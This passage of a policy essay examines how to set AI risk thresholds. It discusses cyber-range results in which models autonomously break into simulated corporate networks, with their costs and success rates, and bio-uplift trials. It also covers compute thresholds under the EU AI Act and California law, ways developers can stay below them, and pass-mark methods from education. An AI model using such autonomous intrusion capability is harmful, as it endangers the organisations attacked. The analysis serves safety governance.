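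Anterola and colleagues looked for a natural break, a point at which something seems to change in kind, so that they wouldn't have to defend a particular percentage, such as 5%. They found one in The Last Ones, a simulated company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder. No model released before 2026 had completed it. Under their rule, a developer must strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of full completions is distinguishable from zero.

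They decide when that is using the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way of calculating a confidence interval for a success rate. The rule applies when the lower end of the interval is above zero. They meant this to prevent the decision from depending on one lucky run.

Requiring the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero is just a more complicated way of requiring at least one success. A single success proves that the true rate isn't zero, so the lower end is above zero however many attempts failed. For one success in ten attempts, the interval runs from about 0.25% to 45%. For one success in 1,000 attempts, the lower end is about 0.0025%.

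Whether a model triggers the rule also depends on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of triggering it in ten attempts, but a 63% chance in 100. Anterola and colleagues would have testers fix the number beforehand, which stops a developer from adjusting it later. But whoever chooses the number still partly decides which models count as dangerous.

A stricter rule could require the lower end to be above 1%, 5% or 10%. With ten attempts, that would take two, three or four successes respectively. GPT-5.5 had two successes, so it would cross the 1% threshold but not the other two. Whoever chose among these thresholds would have to justify a number, which Anterola and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

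A better argument for acting after one success is that a 1% success rate is enough to cause harm if a criminal can try an attack 100 times with few resources and without getting caught. But this argument depends on the resources each attempt takes and how quickly defenders respond, so it still relies on the risk model. It would support a different rule for attacks that defenders can stop after the first failure.

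### How natural is the break?

The jump from no completions to some looks less sudden when measured in steps. In April, AISI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22. Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November, had averaged 11. If AISI had ended the exercise at step 16, Opus 4.6 would almost certainly have finished it at least once, and the first success would have come earlier.

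When a task takes many steps, steady improvement at each step can look like a sudden leap in the model's ability to complete the whole task. Suppose a model has to complete 32 steps in a row and has the same chance of success at each. If that chance is 90%, the model completes the whole task about 3% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds about 19% of the time, and at 98%, about 52%.

Test results also depend on how much computing the model can use. Anterola and colleagues fix a budget of 100 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI researchers had found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails ten times with that budget might therefore succeed with a larger one, which a wealthy criminal group could afford.

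Still, the end of an attack is a more sensible place for a threshold than step 17. An attacker who controls the whole network can steal or lock whatever is on it, while one who gets halfway may gain nothing. The choice is therefore based on harm and isn't capricious. But a half-finished attack can also be dangerous if a skilled person takes over, and a test of a model working alone doesn't measure that danger.

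Anterola and colleagues don't consider this threshold sufficient on its own, so they propose others for models that find new software flaws by themselves and for models that break into well-defended networks from start to finish. Crossing any of these thresholds would trigger closer scrutiny of a model but wouldn't determine whether its developer may release it.

### The results of December 2026

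Models soon came close to the highest of these levels. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It had underestimated the speed of progress before. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, but by February it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

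A natural break is most useful when results are this far apart. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so the 95% confidence interval for its success rate starts at about 74%. A regulator would reach the same verdict on the model with a threshold of 5%, 20% or 50%. When every plausible threshold gives the same verdict, the regulator doesn't need to justify an exact number.

But the gap may only reflect which models AISI tested. A model halfway between Sol and Astra might have succeeded half the time, and then the exact pass mark would have mattered. Other tests show no such gap. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security risks, success on hard tasks rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model succeeded on any of the most difficult tasks. The "first success" therefore came before GPT-6 Astra on Irregular's hard tasks and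 with GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, and it has not yet come on Irregular's most difficult tasks.

The results also cast doubt on the assumptions Anterola and colleagues made in July. They assumed that only 1% of the extra AI-assisted attacks on well-defended organisations would succeed, so these attacks added just $60 million a year. If newcomers using AI matched the 20% success rate used in the calculation for existing attackers, this kind of attack alone would add $1.25 billion.

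Costs matter even more for the number of attempts. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Anterola and colleagues assumed about 7,500 extra attempts a year on large companies worldwide. At $168 each, a single criminal group could pay for all of them with about $1.3 million. Anterola and colleagues warned that the number of attacks might come to depend on what AI can do rather than on how many criminals there are, which seems quite possible at these prices.

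A real attack would be harder than the simulation. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike those of most organisations. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) concluded that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British companies' networks on their own.

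These caveats mainly concern the real-world success rate. AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and no simulation can show how many people would try. The results are therefore strong evidence about one of the three quantities in the formula and weak evidence about the other two.

They also affect what restrictions on access can achieve. The NCSC expects models that anyone can download to have similar abilities during 2027, because they have lagged four to six months behind the leading models. Until then, restricting access to a single model can give defenders several months to prepare, but afterwards it will prevent little harm.

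### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues couldn't produce a threshold when they applied the same formula to biological weapons. The companies' wording was not the main obstacle, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all describe much the same model at their lower level, one that gives substantial help to people with limited expertise or resources.

Analysts have no way to fill in the formula for sophisticated biological attacks. The yearly number of attempts is close to zero, nobody has observed how often a whole attack succeeds, and the number of victims is hypothetical. If analysts overestimate password theft, they may be able to correct the estimate using crime figures, but no such figures exist for biological attacks.

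Tests of AI models cover only parts of the problem. Models get close to full marks on questions about planning. On a test of practical virology problems, leading models score about 52%, compared with about 22% for experts. Trials that cover most of the process show smaller and less consistent effects. In Anthropic's trials, people scored 1.82 times as well with help from one model and 1.97 times as well with a later one, just short of the factor of 2 the company had set in advance as a warning sign. The next model was slightly less helpful. The trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance.

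High scores on planning don't translate directly into risk, because an attacker has to complete every stage. Suppose planning succeeds four times out of five and the physical work succeeds once in 1,000 tries. Perfect advice on planning would raise the overall chance of success by only a quarter. Anterola and colleagues caution against relying on such bottlenecks for long, because attackers may have several ways to complete a stage, and AI combined with laboratory automation is starting to make the physical work easier.

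They do sketch what a future threshold could look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack and how unsure they are. A computer would then run thousands of simulations, each combining different values drawn from the experts' ranges. A model would cross the threshold if the chance of a successful attack at least doubled in a tenth or more of the simulations and the help came at the hardest stages.

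This would use the available knowledge better than a phrase like "significantly help", which Anthropic itself has found hard to apply. But the doubling and the tenth would both need justifying. A ratio, like a percentage limit on risk, also means little without an estimate of the starting risk, and the historical record doesn't contain one.

### A speed limit for AI research

The third danger Anterola and colleagues consider is that AI models take over AI research and speed it up. Every other risk could then grow faster than people can prepare for it, and new models could become harder to control. Because this danger has no precedent, they base the threshold on the speed of progress rather than on estimates of attempts, successes or harm.

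The analysis again starts from the companies' policies. Anthropic's threshold is twice the normal rate of progress, measured over a year, if AI plausibly accounts for much of the increase. OpenAI's is five times the 2024 rate, sustained for "several months". Google DeepMind refers to progress "substantially accelerating" but gives no figure.

The first two thresholds require the same gain in progress if "several" months means three. At twice the normal rate, a company makes 24 months' worth of progress in a year, a gain of 12 months. At five times the normal rate, it makes 15 months' worth in three months, also a gain of 12. If "several" means six, OpenAI's threshold requires a gain of 24 months.

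Anterola and colleagues propose setting the threshold at progress of five times the trend or more, over at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Between November 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's best score on its own version of the index rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days. That is a rate of about 44 points a year, or about 2.7 times its earlier trend of about 16. Mythos Preview, which scored 161, would have needed about 175 to reach the threshold.

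A steady but smaller acceleration could escape this rule. A company that tripled its rate of progress for a whole year would gain 24 extra months of progress, twice what Anthropic's threshold requires, without ever reaching five times the trend. Anterola and colleagues made the rule weak on purpose because they wanted a minimum that all three companies had in effect already accepted. That makes it easier to adopt, but the companies' agreement isn't evidence that a fourfold acceleration would be safe.

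The score alone can't show why progress sped up; a company might just have bought more computers. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress could justify more caution whatever its cause, since it would bring the other dangers closer. They also insist on fixing the years that define the normal trend. If a company kept recalculating the trend from its latest models, progress could accelerate every year without looking unusual.

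Timing is a harder problem. The rule measures how quickly a company improved on its previous models, and the new model could not have helped with that work because it did not exist yet. By the time the threshold applies, the company already has a model that is better at research than the one that produced the acceleration.

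## Using training compute as a stand-in for risk

A developer can't test a model's capabilities before the model exists, but it can calculate training compute in advance, because it has to reserve chips and money for a large run. The EU's AI Act relies on developers being able to do this. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, even if training is still under way.

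In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give several other reasons for counting operations. A developer can make a model do badly on a test without making it less capable, but cutting compute usually makes the model worse. The owner of a data centre can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a run of 10^25 operations at about $7 million and one of 10^26 at $70 million, assuming cheap chip rental and leaving out staff and earlier experiments. The Commission's estimate for 10^25 is higher, at tens of millions of euros.

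Regulators still depend heavily on developers' own figures. In November 2026, an open letter urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what companies declare, including their compute use (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

More compute makes a model better at predicting its training data, and better prediction tends to bring more capabilities. Researchers have measured the effect of compute on prediction in detail and call the resulting formulas *scaling laws*, but the link between prediction and capabilities is looser. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" in its own guidelines, as Slaughter and May notes in *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

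### Counting the operations

A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. For every token of text in training, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. This gives a simple estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

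Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 4.05 × 10^11 and by 1.56 × 10^13 gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU's threshold. Austria's regulator RTR reached the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

One can also estimate training compute from the hardware used. Meta reported using 30.84 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, each of which can perform just under 10^15 operations a second. If the chips worked at 40% of full speed, they performed about 4.4 × 10^25 operations. The two estimates differ by 16%, which doesn't matter for this model but could determine whether a model close to the threshold is counted as above or below it.

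The choice of which operations to count can make a bigger difference. The AI Act's preamble includes later stages of training and the computing used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the first and largest stage, partly because later stages usually added about 1% to the total. That share can now be much larger. In July 2025 the AI company xAI indicated that it had spent about as much computing on the later training of its Grok 4 model as on the first stage. If a developer spends 6 × 10^24 operations on each stage, the total of 1.2 × 10^25 puts its model above the Act's threshold, but the model would fall below it if only the first stage counted.

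### Where the two numbers came from

The White House's October 2023 order set a threshold of 10^26 operations without giving a reason for the figure. Heim and Koessler say the number was meant for future models, and no developer had officially reported training a model with that much compute by July 2024. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

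EU negotiators settled on 10^25 operations that December. The Commission said at the time that this would cover the most advanced models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, whose capabilities nobody yet understood well. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations and Google's older PaLM 2 at about 7 × 10^24. Any threshold between those figures would have separated the same two generations of models, so the aim of covering the most advanced models justified a number in that range without singling out 10^25.

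According to Heim and Koessler, by July 2024 Inflection-2 was the only model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported crossing the threshold of 10^25 operations. But the developer had announced only that training used "~10^25" operations, which could be above or below the threshold.

The Commission's reason shows only that GPT-4 was advanced and poorly understood, not that it was dangerous. Heim and Koessler write that a threshold can be set above, among or below the largest existing models. The White House set its threshold above them, and the EU set its threshold among them. Heim and Koessler also argue that, other things being equal, stricter duties call for a higher threshold. By that principle the two thresholds are the wrong way round, since the US order mainly required reports, while the EU also requires developers to reduce risks and secure their models. The EU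 could still defend its lower threshold if it considers missing a dangerous model worse than burdening a harmless one, but that is a value judgement that no scaling law supports.

California's SB 1047 adopted the federal order's threshold of 10^26 operations and covered models that exceeded it and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses 10^26. By then the federal order had been revoked, and the White House had never explained the figure. Newsom's objection carries less weight against SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure, but it still applies.

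Models have since crossed both thresholds. The research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 above 10^25 by June 2025, and xAI's Grok 3, released that February, was probably the first above 10^26. Later reports conflict. Tech Jack Solutions gave Epoch's count for 10^25 as 12 in April 2026, but its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put the count above 30. The lower count may reflect a narrower definition, and most of the figures behind both counts are estimates. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months.

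### How a capable model can stay below the line

The most serious criticism is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling halves about every eight months. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that December, called V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold, yet V3 matched or beat the original GPT-4 on many tests.

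Training compute also excludes the compute used to run a model. The simulated attacks on company networks showed that a model can do much better when it has more tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so an attack that uses 100 million tokens on a model the size of Llama 3.1 takes about 8 × 10^19 operations, or about 0.0002% of the compute Meta used for training. A criminal could use 1,000 times as many tokens without changing the model's official training compute figure.

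*Distillation* means training a small model on the answers of a large one. Suppose a 405-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of answers, which takes about 8 × 10^23 operations, and a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on them, which takes another 2 × 10^23. The total is only a tenth of the EU's threshold because it excludes the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train the larger model. New York's legislators tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act they passed in 2025, which also covered models distilled from very large ones if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

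A developer might also split a training run between companies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If one company uses 9 × 10^24 operations and a second adds 2.9 × 10^24, the finished model has taken more than 10^25 operations to train, but on a literal reading the second company has no new duties. Regulators could reply that the Act counts cumulative compute and treat the two stages as one run. I found little evidence that companies were doing this when the Commission drafted its rules. Out-Law News reported that the EU's AI Office knew of no modification that used more than the limit proposed at the time, a third of 10^25 operations.

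Some of these criticisms are more serious than others. Lawyers can write rules against splitting a training run to evade a threshold, but no definition of a training run will stop ordinary progress in algorithms from weakening the link between compute and capability.

### What a filter's mistakes cost

Defenders of compute thresholds usually argue that they are only a first filter. Heim and Koessler, who would follow the filter with capability tests, note that other laws work the same way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, although reaching that number does not itself make a platform harmful. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

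The strength of this defence depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose examining a model costs €3 million, a dangerous model that escapes examination does €1 billion of damage on average, and an examination would prevent half of that. Examining a model is then worthwhile if the chance that it is dangerous is above 0.6%, so a regulator should accept well over 100 false alarms to catch one dangerous model. If an examination costs €30 million instead, the threshold rises to 6%, and the regulator should accept only about 16 false alarms.

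In the EU, a developer notifying the Commission that its model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones or poses no systemic risk for other reasons. The extra duties, which include reducing risks, apply unless and until the Commission agrees. An open-source model above the threshold also loses its exemptions, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Heim and Koessler acknowledge that the duties to reduce risks may go further than a crude filter justifies, unless the detailed rules adjust them to test results.

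Missing a dangerous model is harder to correct than flagging a harmless one, because a flagged model goes on to a better test and a missed one may never reach it. The defence of compute as a first filter is therefore much stronger for false alarms than for misses. It supports a low threshold with light requirements, or a higher one backed by some other way of finding dangerous models. It gives little support to a high threshold on its own, especially for models that anyone can download and keep.

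### Up or down?

Lawmakers expected to change these numbers. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The Commission can do so through a *delegated act*, a kind of secondary law, without reopening the Act. The US order gave a similar power to the commerce secretary. California's mechanism is weaker. A state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

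Whether to raise or lower a training compute threshold depends on its purpose, so the power to amend it doesn't settle the direction. Applying past trends to a threshold of 10^25 FLOP over three years shows this.

| Purpose | Trend | 10^25 would become |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the most advanced models | Training compute grows fourfold each year | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| Cover any model as capable as those first covered | Compute needed halves every 8 months | 4.4 × 10^23 |
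| Spare developers below a certain budget | Compute per dollar doubles every 2.1 years | 2.7 × 10^25 |

The top two answers differ by a factor of more than 1,400, far more than the differences that come from how operations are counted. People who agree that the 10^25-operation threshold is out of date may therefore want opposite changes. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Someone worried about efficient models like DeepSeek's would want a lower one.

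The Act's wording favours the first purpose, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But a model doesn't become less useful to a criminal attacking a hospital when a better one appears. Raising the threshold is easier to justify if regulators have learned that the older models are fairly harmless, or if hospitals have improved their defences. Heim and Koessler mention both possibilities and point out that they are missing from the Act's instructions for updating the number.

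A threshold could also move automatically, for instance by staying at a tenth of the largest training run so far. This would keep the number of models covered manageable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, whereas a threshold tied to the largest run would cover only about 15 new models a year. However, if one company trained a model with ten times as much compute as anyone else, its rivals' next models could escape examination without being any safer.

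Another idea is to measure *effective compute*, which adjusts the count of operations for better algorithms. If a new method halves the compute needed for the same performance, each operation counts double. Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now, because the result depends on which performance test is used and regulators would need companies' trade secrets to check it.

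### Limits on companies instead of models

Under SB 53, all developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations have some duties, such as reporting serious incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a full safety framework. New York's amended law uses the same revenue figure.

Revenue is a reasonable measure of whether a company can afford compliance, but a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A start-up that raises $2 billion from investors and spends it all on training may have no revenue. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised billions by 2025 without selling a product. The full duties apply only to companies that pass both limits, so adding the revenue limit can only remove developers from the law's scope, and dangerous models below 10^26 remain uncovered.

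A threshold based on research spending would cover the well-funded start-up. In July 2025 Anthropic suggested covering companies with either about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual spending on research or equipment. A company couldn't avoid such a rule by keeping just one figure low, which matters more than the exact amounts. The rule could also cover a company's smaller models and those it uses only internally, whatever their training compute. It would still not cover a cheap model from a small laboratory, and accountants would have to decide what counts as AI research.

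These company limits are also underdetermined, and nobody has shown that $500 million is better than $400 million. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists which companies to cover among the design choices that will shape for years how California manages AI risks.

### What the Commission has changed

The Commission has already raised a different compute threshold tenfold. Its guidelines use compute to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, a status that brings lighter duties. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the draft set this threshold at 10^22 operations. The final version, from July 2025, set it at 10^23. The Commission explains that 10^23 is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large dataset. By the formula above, such a model would reach 10^22 after 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 after 17 trillion.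 Both are large datasets, so the explanation would support either threshold.

The Commission has been slower to update the 10^25 threshold. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states on an update that September. An internal note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April the Commission had not committed to a change. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed duties for high-risk AI systems such as those used in recruitment. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that it did not defer the duties for general-purpose models. By late November the Commission seems to have neither amended the figure nor published a replacement.

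If a risky model falls below the threshold, the Act's main safeguard is the Commission's power to designate it as posing systemic risk. The Commission can consider the model's capabilities, its number of users and the tools it can operate, among other criteria. But somebody has to notice the model first, and the scientific panel that can alert the Commission has existed only since June 2026. At its second regular meeting, on 23 November, the panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The internal note on priorities for 2026 also listed work on the systemic-risk criteria among the tasks that could wait.

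## Setting the pass mark on an evaluation

Whether a regulator selects models by training compute or in some other way, testers still have to decide which evaluation score is too high. The health ministry could calculate its pass mark because its advisers had said that a model became dangerous once it could break into one network in five. Most evaluations have no such figure. For example, nobody can say how much risk a model poses if it answers 60% of a set of virology questions correctly.

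Schools and licensing boards also have to set pass marks for human candidates, and they have studied the problem for much longer. In *Setting Passing Scores*, Cizek uses a distinction from the educational measurement specialist Michael Kane. A *performance standard* is the lowest level of skill that is good enough for some purpose, and a *passing score* is the point on a test's scale that represents it. In AI policy, a capability threshold corresponds to the performance standard and an evaluation's pass mark to the passing score. Educators have argued since the 1970s about whether anyone can turn a performance standard into a passing score without making an arbitrary choice.

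### Glass's case against pass marks

In *Standards and Criteria* (1976 monograph; 1978 journal article), Glass reviewed six ways of setting a pass mark and rejected them all. He had met experts who each used one percentage for every test without looking at how hard the questions were. One required two-thirds because he was a "liberal guy", another 70% and a third 90%.

How hard a pass mark is to reach depends heavily on which questions are chosen, even when they all test the same narrow skill. On a US reading test, 88% of second-grade pupils could pick out the word "girl" from "goal" and "grill", but only 56% could pick out "firm" from "form" and "farm". A mark of eight out of ten would be much easier to reach on questions like the first than on questions like the second.

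Glass also doubted that a lowest adequate level of skill exists. Whatever the minimum typing speed for a secretary is said to be, some secretary types more slowly and keeps the job. One could instead choose the mark that minimizes the harm from wrong passes and wrong failures, but someone has to judge how bad each mistake is, and people will disagree. Glass concluded that every attempt to derive a pass mark is "either blatantly arbitrary or derives from a set of arbitrary premises".

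He used the word "arbitrary" for several faults. The expert who required two-thirds on every test chose capriciously. A minimum typing speed is underdetermined, since it could be set a little higher or lower. The seriousness of each mistake is a contested premise.

Glass wanted schools to keep testing but to measure change, because people who can't agree on whether a reading score is good enough can usually agree that a higher one is better. He described a Florida school district that replaced its definition of intellectual disability, an IQ below 75, with one that combined several cutoffs. So few pupils met the new definition that the special classes emptied, and their pupils moved to ordinary classes whose teachers had no training for them. After a chaotic month, the district went back to the old definition. Glass would have cut the share of pupils in special classes from about 10% to 7%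 or 8%, seen how the schools coped, and then decided what to do next.

For AI, this could mean a rule that a developer must add safeguards if a new model scores at least ten points higher than the last one on a hacking test. A series of smaller gains would not trigger the rule, because the baseline moves with each release. Glass admitted that his proposal raises the same problem again, because someone still has to decide how much change is too much.

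### The replies

According to Shepard's 1980 review, *Standard Setting Issues and Methods*, James Popham's reply became the most popular. He argued that setting a mark takes judgement, but that judgement need not be capricious, and educators can arrive at reasonable and defensible marks. Ronald Hambleton and James Block also accepted that every method relies on judgement, so the two sides disagreed about how much that matters, not about whether it is true.

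Popham, Hambleton and Michael Scriven argued that a flawed mark is better than none, because if someone will decide who passes anyway, a good test with an imperfect mark should lead to better decisions than no test. Glass thought having no mark might be safer than having "an arbitrary something", though he also wrote that nobody should avoid a necessary task because it involves arbitrary decisions.

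Shepard's position is between the two. She argues that setting a mark carefully doesn't refute Glass, because candidates just above and just below it are still practically indistinguishable. Whether a flawed mark is better than none depends on whether people really have to make a yes-or-no decision, and on whether the benefits outweigh the harm to those who end up on the wrong side.

Linn (2003) makes a similar distinction in *Performance Standards*. A board that licenses doctors can't avoid a pass mark, since it must either license or refuse each candidate, and it has the clear purpose of protecting patients. A state that only wants to know whether its schools are improving can compare average scores without one. A developer deciding whether a model needs extra safeguards is more like the licensing board, while a researcher tracking how fast models improve is more like the state.

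### Three ways to set a mark

For many years, the most widely used method came from a footnote that William Angoff wrote in 1971. A panel of judges first agrees on a description of a borderline candidate, someone with only just enough skill. Each judge then estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of a judge's probabilities is the score that judge expects the candidate to get, and the pass mark is the average of these sums across judges.

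Suppose three judges do this for a test with five questions.

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| *Expected score* | *2.6* | *3.1* | *3.6* |

The three totals average 3.1. Their standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing this by the square root of three gives a standard error of about 0.29, which indicates how much the average would vary from one panel to another. Since scores are whole numbers, a candidate needs four correct answers to pass, although Judge A alone would have accepted three.

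With so few judges, the 95% confidence interval for the mark runs from about 1.9 to 4.3, which covers most of the scale. Twelve judges who disagreed as much would halve the standard error. But the formula assumes randomly chosen judges who work independently, and Cizek notes that real panels often don't meet these conditions. Judges usually discuss their estimates and then revise them. In his example with 13 judges, individual judges' average estimates ranged from 57% to 82% in the first round and from 63% to 79% in the second, while the overall mark rose only from 72.6% to 73.8%. The closer agreement in the second round is weak evidence that the judges were right, because they had seen each other's answers.

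*Setting Performance Standards* (Cizek, Bunch and Koons, 2004) describes the *bookmark method*, which spares judges from estimating a probability for every question. Organisers print a booklet with one question per page, from easiest to hardest. Each judge reads through it and places a bookmark where the borderline candidate's chance of a correct answer first drops below a set figure, usually 67%. A statistical model then converts that page into a level of ability, and that level into a score.

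Some researchers prefer 50% to 67%. A 67% chance means odds of about two to one, and 50% means even odds. In the simplest statistical model, if judges put their bookmarks on the same page under both rules, a candidate needs twice the odds of success on every question to pass under the 67% rule. Perfectly consistent judges would place the bookmark earlier under the 67% rule and arrive at the same pass mark, but Cizek and colleagues did not settle whether real judges can apply one figure more reliably than another.

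The *contrasting-groups method* relies on judgements about people instead of questions. Without looking at the test, teachers sort pupils they know into those who have mastered the subject and those who haven't. Both groups take the test, and the organisers plot each group's scores as a curve. They set the pass mark where the curves cross, which minimises the total number of wrong classifications, or to one side if one kind of mistake is worse.

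This method uses evidence from outside the test, but it moves the judgement to how teachers sort the pupils. If teachers put doubtful pupils in the weaker group, that group's scores rise and so does the pass mark. Shepard reports that on a mathematics test for 11th-grade pupils in New Jersey, the two groups' scores overlapped so much that the calculated mark would have passed everyone, perhaps because the weakest pupils had already dropped out.

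### One test, several marks

These methods usually give different marks, which suggests that they don't all measure the same thing. Linn describes a 1981 study in which separate groups of teachers used four methods on one 60-question reading test for eighth-grade pupils. The marks were 28, 39, 43 and 48. About 2% of pupils would have failed under the lowest mark and about 29% under the highest. In 1989, Richard Jaeger collected 32 comparisons between methods, in which changing the method typically changed the failure rate by a factor of nearly three.

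Changing the judges can matter as much. In North Carolina, panels of teachers, school administrators and counsellors set marks for the same mathematics test. The most lenient panel would have failed 14% of pupils and the strictest 71%.

Some of the differences between methods have a known cause. In Leo Nedelsky's older method, judges cross out the wrong answers that a borderline candidate would recognise and assume the candidate guesses among the rest. The candidate's chance of answering correctly is then 50% with two answers left and 100% with one, so a judge can't choose a value in between, such as 80%. Since judges rarely feel sure enough to cross out every wrong answer, the method tends to give low pass marks. Glass cited a study in which it set the pass mark for a professional exam at 46% of the questions, while another method set it at 69%. He estimated that 63% of candidates would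 pass under the first mark and 7% under the second.

Hambleton defended the methods by arguing that they should give different pass marks because they define mastery differently. Shepard seems right to answer that a school board choosing a method cannot tell which definition it is choosing, and that both results carry the same label, "competent".

Officials can also exploit the differences. Shepard mentions that examiners for US landscape architects switched from Angoff's method to Nedelsky's because it would pass more people, as state boards expected. In Georgia, officials set a low mark for new teachers and then lowered it further to be safe. Too few still passed to fill the schools, so officials replaced the mark with one that supplied enough teachers.

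Using several methods shows how much their results differ, but not which method to use. When Kentucky tried three in 2000, the share of elementary school pupils rated proficient in reading was 15%, 29% or 57%, depending on the method. Committees of teachers considered all three results and recommended a mark that made just over 57% proficient.

Cizek and colleagues say specialists now widely accept that a panel translates a policy into a number rather than finding a boundary that already exists. The methods still rule out some pass marks, since none of the four on the 60-question test was near 10 or 59, but the range they leave covers a third of the test.

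### Human scores as marks

AI developers often compare a model's score with people's scores on the same test. Glass called this method, the first he reviewed, "the performance of others". He objected to California's use of it to let 16-year-olds leave school early if they scored at least as well as the median final-year pupil, because the mark did not show what those pupils could do. Shepard defended California, arguing that final-year pupils were a very relevant group.

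By her reasoning, experts' scores make a good mark for a dangerous skill if experts are the people whose help would be dangerous. But their average score may then be too high a mark. If the lower-scoring half of a group of virologists could also help someone make a weapon, so could a model that scores below the group's median. A raw percentage is also hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions are. Experts averaged only about 22% on the test of practical virology mentioned earlier, because its questions were so hard.

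*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological skills. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues complain that some developers say a model beat the "human average" without saying how expert the humans were. Under the standard, developers would describe whom they recruited, how they got people to do their best, and how the human test differed from the model's. These details can change the human baseline a lot. An expert with ten minutes and no internet access will probably score lower than the same expert with a day and a library, and a lower human score makes the model look more dangerous.

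### The marks xAI chose

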